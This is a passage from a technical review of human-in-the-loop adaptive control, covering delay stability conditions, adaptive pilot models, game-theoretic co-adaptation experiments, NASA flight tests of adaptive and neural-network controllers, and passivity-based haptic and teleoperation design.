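A0 holds the effects that act at once and Aτ those that arrive after the operator's delay. The process follows the reference model, with everything bounded, if every solution s of

det( s·I − A0 − Aτ·e^(−τs) ) = 0

has a negative real part. Each solution corresponds to a pattern of motion that grows or decays at a rate given by its real part. The delay makes the number of solutions infinite.

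A0 and Aτ contain only the operator model and the reference model, so neither the unknown process nor the learning rate affects the test. In effect, the test checks whether this operator could control a machine that behaved exactly like the reference model. A designer can run it before building the adaptive part.

In the one-state example, suppose the operator's command is five times the error, applied after a delay. With k = 1, the loop is stable up to a delay of 0.36 seconds. Doubling k makes the reference model twice as fast and halves the limit to 0.18 seconds. An operator with a delay of 0.3 seconds could keep the loop stable at k = 1 but not at k = 2.

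However, a gentler reference model is not always safer. In a numerical example, Yucelen and colleagues modelled a pilot tracking a pitch angle. They derived the reference model by trading off tracking error against control effort, and varied the penalty on effort, with a higher penalty giving a gentler model.

| Pilot's delay | Is the loop stable? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.386 s | Yes, at every penalty tried |
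| 0.386 to 0.551 s | Yes at low penalties, no at middling ones, yes again at high ones |
| Above 0.551 s | No at low penalties, yes at high ones |

With a half-second delay, gradually slowing a fast reference model would take the loop from stable to unstable and back to stable. At that delay, a heavy enough penalty on pitch error removed the instability, while a heavier penalty on accumulated error widened the unstable range. Weakening a response to accumulated error was also part of the fix for the Boeing 777's oscillation on landing.

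This theorem belongs to the class with the strongest assumptions about the operator. It requires that the operator follow a linear equation with a known delay and never learn. *Human-in-the-loop systems with inner and outer feedback control loops* extends this setup to vehicles with a guidance system between the operator and the adaptive controller.

### A model of an operator who adapts

People change how they steer when a process changes, so a fixed equation for the operator can make the loop look more or less stable than it is. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, by Tohidi and Yildiz, represents the operator with model reference adaptive control, a method normally used to design controllers. The reference model is the crossover model, so the simulated operator adjusts its gains until operator and process together respond as McRuer's pilots did.

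Delay complicates this because the operator's command takes effect τ seconds later and should suit the state at that time. The model therefore predicts the state τ seconds ahead from the present state and the commands that have not yet taken effect. Because the process is uncertain, the weights in this prediction must also adapt.

An ordinary Lyapunov function is no longer enough, since what happens next depends on the recent past as well as on the present. A Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional adds terms that accumulate over the last τ seconds, in this case the squared rates at which the operator's parameters have been changing. Tohidi and Yildiz show that the total cannot rise as long as

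2τ · ( |x|² + |u|² + the accumulated u² over the last τ seconds ) < q,

where x is the combined state of operator and process, u is the operator's decision, delayed by τ, and q is a constant of the design. For given starting conditions there is therefore some delay τ* below which everything stays bounded and the error tends to zero. Larger starting disturbances leave room for less delay. The theorem guarantees that τ* exists, which is weaker than showing that it exceeds a human delay of 0.3 seconds.

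The proof assumes that the person's delay is constant and known, that the person's muscle dynamics are known, and that some setting of the person's gains would reproduce the crossover model exactly. Tohidi and Yildiz do not claim that pilots make decisions this way, only that the resulting loop behaves similarly.

In the test, eleven students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a laptop screen. The target's path combined seven sine waves, the fastest at 1.5 radians per second. After 70 seconds, the simulated process changed without warning. In the main case, its transfer function went from 4/(s + 1) to 6/(s + 0.5), which made the process more sensitive and slower to settle. Each student had first practised for 200 seconds, with different changes at different times.

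A fixed operator model tuned to the original process became unstable after the process changed. With that model, the new loop is stable only for delays up to 0.22 seconds, and the participants' delays averaged 0.3 seconds. The participants kept control, and the adaptive model's output stayed almost entirely within the range of theirs. A designer who relied on the fixed model would have predicted an instability that people avoided by adapting.

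The statistical evidence for the adaptive model is weaker than it looks. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* reports six cases, covering three kinds of process with sudden or gradual changes, and finds no significant average difference between the model and the participants in any of them. But each participant's score is the average difference over time, so positive and negative errors cancel, and a model that oscillated around the participants' response could also show no significant difference.

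The equations that Tohidi and Yildiz fitted to the responses imply a phase margin of about 34 degrees for the participants and 30 for the model before the change. Afterwards, the participants still had about 31 degrees, but the model had only 13. The participants had lowered their crossover frequency slightly, from 3.9 to 3.5 radians per second, while the model had raised its own from 3.5 to 4.5. These are approximate fits to averaged data, but the model still changed crossover frequency, the quantity that matters most for stability, in the opposite direction from the participants. In this case the error was pessimistic, because the model had a smaller phase margin than the participants did.

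### When operator and controller both adapt

In Tohidi and Yildiz's simulation, the pilot adapts to a process that changes but does not adapt to the pilot. Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, model an adaptive pilot flying an aircraft that has its own adaptive controller. They cite unfavourable interactions between pilots and such controllers in flight tests as one reason to study the two together.

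The proof uses the stick's end stops, which the earlier stability limit left out. Because of them, the pilot's command can never exceed a fixed size, so the reference model inside the aircraft stays bounded whatever the pilot does, and the controller's tracking error tends to zero. To the pilot, the aircraft and its controller then look like a linear system whose parameters drift within limits.

The result is weaker than Tohidi and Yildiz's because the pilot is now adapting to a system that is itself changing. For delays up to some τ*, the pilot's errors settle into a bounded region around the desired response but may not vanish, so an unpleasant oscillation can remain within that region.

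Habboush and Yildiz also show how the pilot's learning rate enters. In simplified form, their argument covers delays for which

τ · (A + B·γ²) < q,

where γ is the pilot's learning rate and A and B depend on how large the signals can become. Faster learning by the pilot lowers the delay that the proof can cover, and slower learning enlarges the region of remaining error. A pilot who learns too fast for the proof is not necessarily in danger.

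A simulation by Habboush and Yildiz suggests that a controller can adapt too slowly. They modelled a Boeing 747 in cruise, with its equations altered to make it unstable by itself. The simulated pilot had a delay of 0.3 seconds, and after 35 seconds the elevator, which controls pitch, lost 40% of its effectiveness. When the controller adapted quickly, the aircraft followed the pilot's target well. When they cut one of the controller's learning rates to a hundredth of its value, tracking deteriorated, the pilot's commands and the controller's output oscillated rapidly, and the commands hit their limits. The slow controller had left much of the stabilising to the pilot, whose responses were delayed. No human pilot took part, so this result is only a prediction from the equations.

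### Mutual adaptation as a game

The adaptive pilot models assume that both parties are trying to follow a reference, but the parties may have different aims. A driver may prefer a different line through a bend from the one programmed into the car, or an exoskeleton may save battery power by making the wearer work harder. Game theory covers this case by giving each party its own objective function, whose value depends on both parties' actions.

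In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025), Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden tested the idea with three groups of 20 people. Each person moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height was the person's cost, which depended on the hand position h and on a hidden number m that a machine adjusted. In the first experiment, the machine's cost was ½m² − hm + h². For any given h, this is lowest when m = h, so the machine moved m towards h by gradient descent, changing m in the direction that lowered its cost.

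A simplified example, with a different cost from the experiment's, shows why the machine's speed matters. Suppose the person's cost is ½(h − 1)² + ½m², where h is the person's action and m is the machine's. If m hardly moves, the person treats it as fixed and settles at h = 1, and m slowly drifts to 1 as well. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing alone. If m instantly follows h, the person feels the combined effect of both and settles at h = 0.5, where the cost is lower. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads, knowing how the other will respond.

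| Machine's behaviour | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts very slowly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follows at once (m = h) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Exaggerates (m = 3h) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.025 |

In the bottom row, the designer chooses the machine's rule with the person's response in mind. Every hand movement now has a large effect, so the person's best choice is to move very little. This lowers the machine's cost but raises the person's.

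The experiments followed the same pattern. In the first, each person faced seven learning rates twice, in random order. The typical outcome was at the Nash equilibrium for the slowest rate and moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person as leader, for the fastest. People's costs fell with this shift, and they did not need to know that another player existed to benefit from leading it.

In the second experiment, the machine varied its rule slightly between trials, estimated how the person responded, and then adopted the best rule given that estimate. Repeating this moved play towards a point where each side's expectation of the other is correct. The people gained and the machine lost, despite its better model of the person. The shift was statistically clear only in the rules the players followed, not in their actions.

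The third machine had no such model. It tried slightly different slopes for its rule, measured its own cost, and kept adjusting the slope to reduce that cost. Its cost fell to within statistical error of the lowest it could achieve, which left the people worse off even though they were still choosing well in response to what they felt. A loop can therefore be stable but settle at a point that is bad for the operator. Chasnov and colleagues conclude that designers may need to limit algorithms like this one when the machine's goals differ from the person's.

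These conclusions rest partly on failing to detect a difference between measured and predicted outcomes, which is modest evidence with 20 people per group. The task also did not involve a physical process with its own momentum or delay.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) continued the work with human participants, varying the AI's learning rate and how the screen displayed the cost. Isa (2024) found the same shift from a Nash to a Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine sped up in simulations with 64 inputs for a simulated human and 128 for the machine. The effect therefore extends beyond a single hand movement and a single hidden number, at least when the human is simulated.

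### When learning rates affect stability

So far, the machine's learning rate has changed where the players end up. Whether they settle at all is a separate question. Suppose both follow their own gradients continuously, the person at rate a and the machine at rate b. Near an equilibrium, small deviations die away if

a·Chh + b·Cmm > 0 and Chh·Cmm > Chm·Cmh.

Chh and Cmm measure how steeply each player's cost rises when that player moves away from the equilibrium, and Chm and Cmh measure how strongly each player's preferred direction depends on the other's action. At a well-defined Nash equilibrium, Chh and Cmm are positive, so the first condition holds at any learning rates, and the second does not contain the rates. An equilibrium that is both stable and Nash therefore stays stable however fast either side learns, as Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stability of Gradient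 Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* for players with one action each.

Joint learning can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, where one player could do better by changing alone. Whether such a point is stable can depend on the learning rates. In a companion paper on players with many actions, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) prove that every Nash equilibrium is stable and robust to learning rates when the players' interests are directly opposed. There is no such general guarantee when interests only partly conflict, which is the more likely case for assistance, and they give a condition under which the equilibrium is unstable. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics*, add that joint learning can circle for ever, and that giving the players accurate expectations of each other can stabilise it.

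In the experiments, changing the machine's learning rate changed the outcome. It could not have moved the equilibrium if people had simply followed their gradients as though the machine's action m were fixed, so they evidently responded to the machine's reactions as well. A theorem that models the person as a gradient follower can therefore be mathematically correct but predict the wrong equilibrium.

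The theorem also assumes that both sides adjust continuously and without delay. Under those conditions, the two correctors at the start would remove the error however strongly they corrected. They fail because each makes a large correction before seeing what the other has done. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of machine learning for social and economic policy, describes a related problem in which two sides adapt at similar speeds, so each is always optimised for the other's past behaviour. One remedy is to have one side adapt much faster, so that it settles before the slower side moves. In a physical loop, this works only if the faster side can adapt without destabilising the process, and the 747 simulation shows that leaving the fast work to the human can be the wrong choice.

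### Learned assistance in 2025 and 2026

Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, used game theory to control a motorised wrist exoskeleton. Thirty people wore the exoskeleton with a one-kilogram load and followed a path shown on a screen. The exoskeleton repeatedly estimated each wearer's priorities from recent movements, solved a game over a short future period, and applied the first command of the solution.

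The robot's cost includes a dial λ, from 0 to 1. For a single joint, it has the form

Jr = ½ ∫ [ (1 − λ)·R·ur² + λ·R·uh² + S ] dt,

where ur and uh are the efforts of robot and human, R is a weight, and S mainly penalises tracking error. At λ = 0 the robot economises on its own effort and helps least. At λ = 1 it spares the wearer.

Hafs and colleagues found that the interaction stayed stable, although it differed between wearers, and that the robot reduced the wearers' effort. Each wearer behaved consistently over time, and changing λ changed how they behaved. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people and the robot were adapting to each other.

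The mathematics guarantees only that each short game has a Nash equilibrium. This result assumes that the wearer minimises a combination of error and effort and corrects position and velocity errors independently, that both sides know the path, and that departures from the path stay small. The result does not prove that a long series of games, each based on a new estimate of the wearer, will settle; the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

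Another approach restricts what a neural network may do to the operator's command. In Juston, Gisi and colleagues' *APECS* (2025), the network can strengthen or weaken a command but cannot reverse it, act when the operator gives no command, or exceed the range of the controls. A Lipschitz bound also limits the change in output to a constant L times the change in the operator's input. The designers train the network in advance to balance the operator's own style against an expert controller, so it does not keep learning in use.

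In simulated path-following, the assisted system performed 4.5% better than the operator alone and 9% better than an unconstrained network trained the same way. The operator was a computer program that the researchers tuned to steer badly, so the test provides little evidence of how people would adapt to the network.

The bound on L prevents the sudden steepening of response that has set off oscillations in fly-by-wire aircraft, but it doesn't make the loop stable. With L at 1.5, the network could still use up a pilot's typical gain margin. The network also receives the tracking error as an input, which creates a second feedback path around the operator. The bound doesn't limit this path, because it applies only to how strongly the output depends on the operator's hand.

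## What happened when pilots flew with adaptive and neural-network controllers?

Most of the evidence so far on pilots and adaptive controllers comes from equations and simulated operators. Between 2006 and 2013, NASA had test pilots fly with adaptive controllers in three flight programmes: a neural network on an NF-15B, three simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, and a rocket's adaptive autopilot on the same F/A-18. In each programme, pilots flew precise tasks with the adaptation off and on, usually with a simulated failure.

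In the first two programmes, the pilots rated each task in two parts: reaching the target (gross acquisition) and staying on it (fine tracking). They used the Cooper-Harper scale, on which ratings of 1 to 3 count as Level 1 (satisfactory), 4 to 6 as Level 2 and 7 to 9 as Level 3. All three programmes also used the PIO rating scale from the US military standard MIL-STD-1797B. In shortened form:

| PIO rating | Meaning |
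|---|---|
| 1 | No unwanted motion |
| 2 | Abrupt or tight control causes unwanted motion, but the pilot can prevent it without harming the task |
| 3 | Unwanted motion starts easily, and preventing it costs performance or considerable effort |
| 4 | Abrupt or tight control causes oscillation, and the pilot must reduce gain or abandon the task |
| 5 | Abrupt or tight control causes growing oscillation, and the pilot must release or freeze the stick |
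| 6 | Even normal control, or a disturbance, can cause growing oscillation |

### A neural network on the NF-15B

The NF-15B was a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. Its research controller used a simplified aerodynamic model to work out which surface movements would make the aircraft follow a reference model, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. Three neural networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added further corrections. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues explain in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the networks changed their weights in flight until the error shrank. The new weights could strengthen or weaken the feedback, hold a surface off centre, or feed motion in one axis into the commands for another. The designers made the networks ignore small errors and capped their weights. A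 monitor disconnected the system if the networks' output went out of range or changed quickly for too long.

Engineers simulated two kinds of failure. The first changed how the canards responded to the angle of the oncoming air, which the aircraft relies on for stability in pitch. At the most severe setting, the canards moved half as far as normal and in the wrong direction. The second froze the left half of the tailplane at its position for steady flight (trim) or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. The tailplane controls both pitch and roll, so with one half frozen, a pitch command also rolls the aircraft.

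Two pilots flew in formation beside an F-18 and tracked a turning F-18 through a gunsight. The network clearly helped Pilot A with the canard failure. His or her PIO rating in formation went from 1 to 4 when the failure began and returned to 1 with the network on. Pilot B found fine tracking in formation better with the network but gross acquisition slightly worse. In the gunsight task, Pilot B's pitch control improved a little but sideways control got worse. The failure was milder than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct.

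The frozen tailplane was a harder test. Where Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately, the table gives both.

| Task and frozen position | Pilot | PIO rating, network off | PIO rating, network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation, trim | A | 3 | 4, then 3 |
| Formation, trim | B | 4 | pitch 2, roll 4 |
| Formation, 2° from trim | A | 2 | 1 |
| Formation, 2° from trim | B | 2 | pitch 2, roll 5 |
| Formation, 4° from trim | A | 2 | 2 |
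| Formation, 4° from trim | B | 2 | pitch 2, roll 2 |
| Gunsight, trim | A | 2 | 3 |
| Gunsight, trim | B | pitch 2, roll 2 | pitch 5, roll 1 |
| Gunsight, 2° from trim | B | pitch 2, roll 2 | pitch 4, roll 2 |
| Gunsight, 4° from trim | A | 4 | 4 |

The roll oscillations appeared in formation, when Pilot B tracked aggressively in pitch and the coupling between the axes made the aircraft roll. B gave roll control in fine tracking a Cooper-Harper rating of 7, which is Level 3, at two of the three frozen positions. In the gunsight task, the oscillation was in pitch. B described the sight's path back to the target as "almost like a half figure-eight" and felt no tendency to oscillate when flying with lower gain. Pilot A thought the network reduced the coupling, but B found it far more noticeable with the network on.

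Bomben and colleagues identify one way learning could make oscillation more likely. When a pilot moves the aircraft's stick abruptly, its response briefly differs from the reference model's even if nothing is wrong. Those normal errors tended to drive the weights towards stronger feedback, which could cause a lasting oscillation. Learning also took time. Flying in formation with the tailplane frozen at trim, Pilot A noticed a marked improvement after about 30 seconds, when the recorded weights also changed. A pilot who needed precise control immediately after a failure would not yet have had that benefit.

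The pilots were adapting too. With the tailplane frozen at trim and the network off, Pilot A's Cooper-Harper ratings improved from 6 and 5 on one flight to 3 and 3 on the next. For safety, the test plan had progressed from mild failures to severe ones, which gave the pilots time to get used to them. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing in guest pilots who would face a severe failure first. They also found that the controller needed extensive tuning, often in the piloted simulator, which gives reason to doubt that an adaptive system will cope with failures nobody foresaw.

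NASA flew an improved version in 2008. According to Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, engineers changed the networks' inputs, made the weights decay over time and simplified the rule for ignoring small errors. The results improved significantly. The aircraft made its last flight on 30 January 2009 (Bosworth, 2009, *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation*).

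### Three adaptive controllers on the F/A-18

NASA's next programme used simpler controllers, mainly because they are easier to test. Every additional filter, input and adjustable setting gives engineers more behaviour to check. The US Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft when Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues published *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* (2011).

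The team added three versions of model reference adaptive control to the F/A-18's non-adaptive research controller:

- **The basic version** had effectively one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, with an update rule like the one in the one-state example earlier.
- **The damped version** had the same parameters, but its update rule slowed learning during large motions and damped oscillations in the parameters.
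- **The extended version** added another parameter for each axis to cancel disturbances, such as pitching caused by a roll command.

| Condition | Effect of adaptation on handling ratings |
|---|---|
| No failure | Basic and damped versions stayed at Level 1; the extended version fell to a rating of 5 in gross acquisition |
| Pitch damping cut by 80% | All three improved gross acquisition; fine tracking hardly changed |
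| Roll damping cut by 117%, which reverses its sign | All three improved gross acquisition; the extended version restored Level 1 fine tracking |
| Sideways stick also pitches the aircraft | Ratings generally improved with complexity; the extended version matched the healthy aircraft in fine tracking |
| Left half of tailplane frozen | No improvement in gross acquisition; one of two pilots rated fine tracking better with the basic version |

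The most dangerous event came with the damped version, even though its extra terms were meant to prevent excessive adaptation. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues reconstruct it from the recordings in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers* (2011). Pilot A was following another aircraft closely, with the roll-damping failure engaged. Air spiralling off the leader's wingtip pushed on one wing and produced a steady roll error. The update rule multiplies the error by the roll rate, so while the error stayed constant, every roll in one direction pushed the adaptive parameter the same way. The parameter drifted from the value that cancelled the failure to zero, which brought the failure back. About two seconds later it reached the opposite value, which doubled the failure's effect, and a severe roll oscillation followed.

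Pilot A repeated the task, and only the second attempt counted towards the ratings. The first attempt may have led A to fly the second more gently, since A's roll commands in gross acquisition were 20 to 50% larger with the other two versions than with the damped one. As a result, the damped version had A's lowest tracking error of the three in that task, but it also had A's worst rating. In the pitch-damping test, the damped version also brought A's fine-tracking error back to about the healthy aircraft's level, yet A rated it 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft. The theorems in the previous section concern the error between the aircraft and the reference model, but a pilot also cares whether the aircraft will respond to the next stick movement as it did to the last.

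With no failure present, the extended version's disturbance parameter oscillated when Pilot A manoeuvred aggressively, which changed the pitch response from moment to moment. The pilot had to ease off and wait for the motion to die out, and gave a PIO rating of 3.

By a measure that Schaefer and colleagues derived from the Cooper-Harper ratings, adaptation improved fine-tracking performance by roughly 50% on average across the tailplane and coupling failures. The basic version provided part of that gain with no significant side effects in flight. In early simulator tests, however, rapid pilot commands had made it adapt so far that the control surfaces hit their rate limits and the loop became unstable. Its good flight record therefore depends partly on how the pilots flew.

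### Steering a simulated rocket

The third programme tested the autopilot of NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), a large rocket. The F/A-18's research computer made the jet's pitch response imitate the rocket's, including the effects of its bending structure and sloshing fuel. *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (Hanson, Miller and colleagues, 2015) examined whether the adaptive part should stay on if an astronaut took over the steering.

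That part multiplies the autopilot's ordinary command by a gain. The gain rises when the rocket fails to follow its commands. It falls when the control signal contains fast oscillations, which would normally mean the autopilot is exciting the structure or the fuel. Otherwise it drifts back to 1. It can range from 0.5 to 2.

Two pilots flew 25 trajectories, each lasting about 70 seconds. They used the stick to command pitch rate while a needle showed how far the nose was from a path that fell at 0.75 degrees per second. NASA had no official design for manual steering, so the team built a prototype.

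The team measured workload in two ways. Aggressiveness is the average size of the pilot's commands after removing any slow trend, as a fraction of the available range. Duty cycle is the number of reversals per second, counting only changes of at least 10% of that range. One can be high while the other is low. In one run, Pilot B held the stick at full travel and reversed it about every eight seconds, which gave high aggressiveness and a low duty cycle.

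| Case | Simulated condition | Runs | Effect of the adaptive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal rocket | 8 | PIO ratings the same or worse in all four pairs of runs; workload higher in three |
| 5 | Two engines jam at full deflection, one after the other | 4 | Larger tracking error; PIO ratings the same or slightly worse, except B's for fine tracking |
| 7 | Wind shear, and two engines jam together | 5 | PIO ratings the same or slightly worse; a growing oscillation on one of A's two runs |
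| 15 | Gain too high, with sloshing fuel | 2 | B completed the run; without it, a growing oscillation ended the run at about 48 seconds |
| 16 | Gain too high, with unstable bending | 2 | The rocket exceeded its bending limit either way, but much later |
| 17 | Gain too high, with unstable pitch | 4 | Both pilots used less aggressive commands, and B's PIO rating improved; without it, both lost the simulated rocket |

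In their conference slides, Hanson and colleagues report that about 80% of the runs received a PIO rating of 3 or worse, with or without adaptation. They describe the harm in cases 0, 5 and 7 as small and the benefit in cases 15 to 17 as large.

The adaptive gain helped when it needed to be lowered. In the other cases, moderately aggressive stick movements were fast enough to register as structural vibration, so the algorithm lowered the gain. The rocket became sluggish, the pilot pushed harder, and the gain fell further. Miller, Orr and colleagues (2015), in *Airborne Simulation of Launch Vehicle Dynamics*, say that the algorithm in effect "fights the pilot". Abrupt inputs lowered the gain here, whereas they had tended to raise the NF-15B's gains. Both update rules used signals that the pilot had produced as if they reflected the vehicle's own behavior.

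On Pilot A's first adaptive run in case 7, the adaptive gain varied fourfold, between 0.5 and 2. This gain acts inside the rocket's own control loop, so the pilot's loop gain may have changed by less. But even a twofold change would exceed a pilot's typical gain margin of 1.5. Pilot A called the oscillation divergent and rated the run "a good, solid five".

Hanson and colleagues recommend against using the adaptive gain with manual steering unless engineers change the design. They suggest filtering the pilot's commands or making the stick stiffen when the pilot moves it quickly. Changing the adaptive algorithm could also work, but it was much further along in development than the manual mode and performed well under the autopilot. The pilots never did better than the autopilot with adaptation on. But in case 7 without adaptation, manual steering kept structural loads within limits where the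 autopilot alone would have lost the rocket.

### What two pilots can show

Pilot A flew the normal rocket without adaptation at the start of the flight and again at the end. The PIO rating was 5 the first time and 3 the second. At first, A corrected every error tightly, but by the end A set a pitch rate and mostly left it alone. A said of the second rating that "it's partially the way I flew it". The two-point shift in ratings is large compared with the differences the slides report between adaptation on and off in cases 0, 5 and 7.

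To compare runs, Hanson and colleagues assume that pilots' technique stayed much the same within each back-to-back pair. The pilots' comments generally support this, but pilot A reported changing technique "a lot" between the two back-to-back adaptive runs in case 7. In the second run, the gain stopped swinging between its limits and the tracking error fell to about what it was without adaptation. The pilot's rating improved to 4 according to the paper, or 3 according to the slides. This is good evidence that a pilot can avoid the interaction by flying gently, but astronauts would probably steer by hand only after a failure, when people tend to correct harder.

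Practice probably does not explain the harm in case 7. Pilot A flew the adaptive runs after the run without adaptation, so any learning should have favoured the adaptive gain. The pilots' expectations are harder to rule out, because they set up each run on a cockpit display and probably knew when adaptation was on.

The recordings are more convincing than the ratings. They show fast stick movements, then the algorithm's response, then the fall in gain. On Pilot B's second run with the normal rocket, the stick movements were slower and the gain stayed near 1. One recording of fast movements followed by a fall in gain proves that the interaction can happen, but two pilots are too few to establish how often it happens. If one pilot in five were prone to a particular oscillation, there would be a 64% chance that neither of two randomly chosen pilots was. The failures were also few, and engineers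 had chosen them in advance, so good results with them are weak evidence about other kinds of damage.

### Work since then

A later programme tried giving the pilot better cues. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes tests in a Learjet that can imitate other aircraft. The system combined an adaptive controller from earlier flight tests with warnings to the pilot through forces on the controls. Three test pilots each flew two sorties with simulated failures. Pilots have also flown F-16s with safety filters, which intervene only when a command would lead to danger. The SLS's adaptive gain later worked as intended on the rocket's first launch, an uncrewed flight in 2022 that nobody steered.

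Design methods for learned control have developed further. Emami and colleagues cover methods up to deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a control policy by trial and error, with applications to satellites, quadrotors and fixed-wing aircraft. The piloted neural-network flights in their history all come from the NF-15B programme. They still list fast learning as a hazard in direct adaptive control, because it raises the gain, which can saturate the actuators and excite motions missing from the model. They add that many controllers consisting of a single network trained without a model of the aircraft still lack a firm proof of stability.

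## Can stability be guaranteed without a model of the operator?

A proof based on an equation for the operator would need a new equation whenever the operator changed technique, as NASA's Pilot A did between runs. For machines that a person holds, such as a surgical robot's handle or a joystick that pushes back, engineers can often do without the equation. They assume only that the person is passive, which means the person never gives out more energy than they have received and stored.

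### The energy argument

Suppose a hand pushes a handle with force f while the handle moves at velocity v. Energy flows into the handle at the rate f·v. When the handle drives the hand back, f·v is negative and energy flows out. The handle is passive if, at every time t ≥ 0,

E(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(τ)·v(τ) dτ ≥ 0,

where E(0) is the energy it stored at the start. Springs, masses and dampers are passive. A motor may not be, because it can draw on a power supply.

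An equivalent definition uses the stored energy S, which may not rise faster than energy flows in. When hand and handle move together, the energy that enters one leaves the other, so

Ṡ(handle) ≤ f·v and Ṡ(hand) ≤ −f·v.

Added together, these show that the total stored energy never rises, so oscillations cannot keep growing, and friction makes them die away. The reasoning is the same as in the Lyapunov proofs for adaptive controllers, except that nobody has to write down the formula for the hand's stored energy, as long as one exists.

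A manufacturer can therefore test the machine alone and certify it for every passive user. Weir and Colgate note in *Stability of Haptic Displays* that the designer then does not need to analyse the machine with each possible person. *Phase-Independent Dynamic Movement Primitives With Applications to Human-Robot Co-manipulation* (2024) gives such a proof for a robot arm that a person pushes by hand along a path stored in software.

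### A wall made of software

Haptic devices let people feel virtual objects through a motorised handle. The standard test is a virtual wall. When the handle is at depth x inside the wall, the computer commands an outward force of K·x plus B times the handle's velocity, where K is the wall's stiffness and B is its virtual damping.

A real spring would be passive, but the computer reads the position only once every T seconds and holds the force constant in between. On the way in, the held force belongs to a shallower position, so the user does less work than a real spring would require. On the way out, it belongs to a deeper position, so the wall returns too much. At speed v the handle moves a distance v·T between readings, and the error each time is

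½·K·(v·T)².

Physical damping b in the mechanism dissipates b·v²·T over the same interval, which covers the error if b is at least K·T/2. Weir and Colgate offer this as an intuitive version of the exact condition from Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems Application to haptic interfaces*:

b > K·T/2 + |B|.

For a wall with K = 1000 N/m, a reading every millisecond and no virtual damping, the bound is 0.5 N·s/m. A user who moves the handle at 10 centimetres per second would feel a drag of only 0.05 newtons. With a reading every 10 milliseconds, the same wall needs ten times the damping.

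An engineer may therefore have to add friction to the handle to make a virtual wall feel harder. Virtual damping cannot replace this friction because it increases the amount of physical friction required. But the computer can use negative virtual damping to hide the extra friction when the handle is moving freely.

Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, closed a gap in the original proof and confirmed that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the damping is too low, the device could oscillate with at least one passive operator. But that operator may be far stiffer than any human arm, and calculations with realistic arms allow much stiffer walls than the passivity condition does.

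### How delay creates energy

Delay makes the requirement much stricter. Roberts and colleagues show that if the wall's force arrives n readings late, a damping above (2n + 1)·K·T/2 + B is enough, for B of zero or more. For the wall above, a delay of a tenth of a second raises the bound from 0.5 to about 100 N·s/m. With that much damping, the user would have to push with 10 newtons to move the handle through empty space at 10 centimetres per second.

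Remote operation involves delays of this size. Suppose an operator moves a handle to control a distant robot that is stirring a thick liquid, which resists in proportion to speed. A link sends the handle's velocity to the robot and returns the force that the robot meets. Without delay, the operator feels the drag. With a round-trip delay of half a second, the operator feels the drag from the movement half a second earlier. If the operator's hand swings back and forth once a second, it has reversed direction by the time the force arrives, so the force pushes it the way it is already going. The motors then supply energy to both the liquid and the operator.

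Wave variables are a common remedy for this. Instead of sending velocity one way and force the other, the two ends exchange the combinations

p = (β·v + f)/√(2β) and q = (β·v − f)/√(2β),

where β is a constant that the designer chooses. The power f·v equals ½p² − ½q², so ½p² is the power that travels outward and ½q² the power that travels back. A delayed wave delivers the energy that entered the link earlier, and the link stores only the energy of the waves in transit, which is never negative. The link is therefore passive for any constant delay, even one that the designer does not know.

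The drawback is that the link distorts what the operator feels. For slow movements and a one-way delay D, it adds an apparent mass of β·D in free space and makes a rigid obstacle feel like a spring of stiffness β/D. With β = 20 N·s/m and D = 0.25 seconds, the handle feels 5 kilograms heavier in free space, and a solid wall seems to give way by 12.5 centimetres under a push of 10 newtons. A larger β makes the wall feel stiffer but also makes the handle feel heavier.

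A passivity observer keeps a running total of the net energy that has entered the device or link. When the total falls below zero, a passivity controller adds enough damping to remove the deficit. Most of the time this doesn't change what the operator feels, but the damping can come on as a sudden jolt. A long period of dissipation also raises the total, so an oscillation can then grow until it brings the total below zero.

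### Are people passive?

Shahbazi, Atashzar and colleagues (2018), in *Position-Force Domain Passivity of the Human Arm in Telerobotic Systems*, note that the traditional remedies for delay assume a passive human arm. Early measurements supported this assumption. Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues had a robot displace a person's relaxed hand and measured how the arm pulled back. Hogan then analyzed those data and found that the part of the arm's stiffness that no arrangement of springs could produce was negligible. That part would let the hand deliver energy each time it moved around a closed path.

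Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli (2013), in *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?*, repeated the relaxed test and added one in which the person resisted. A 23-year-old man held a robot's handle with his elbow in a sling. In some trials he relaxed while the robot moved his hand by about 5 millimetres. In others he tried to keep his hand on a marked spot while the robot pushed with 2 or 5 newtons. The researchers fitted a mass, damping and stiffness to his responses and checked whether the fitted model was passive up to 10 cycles per second.

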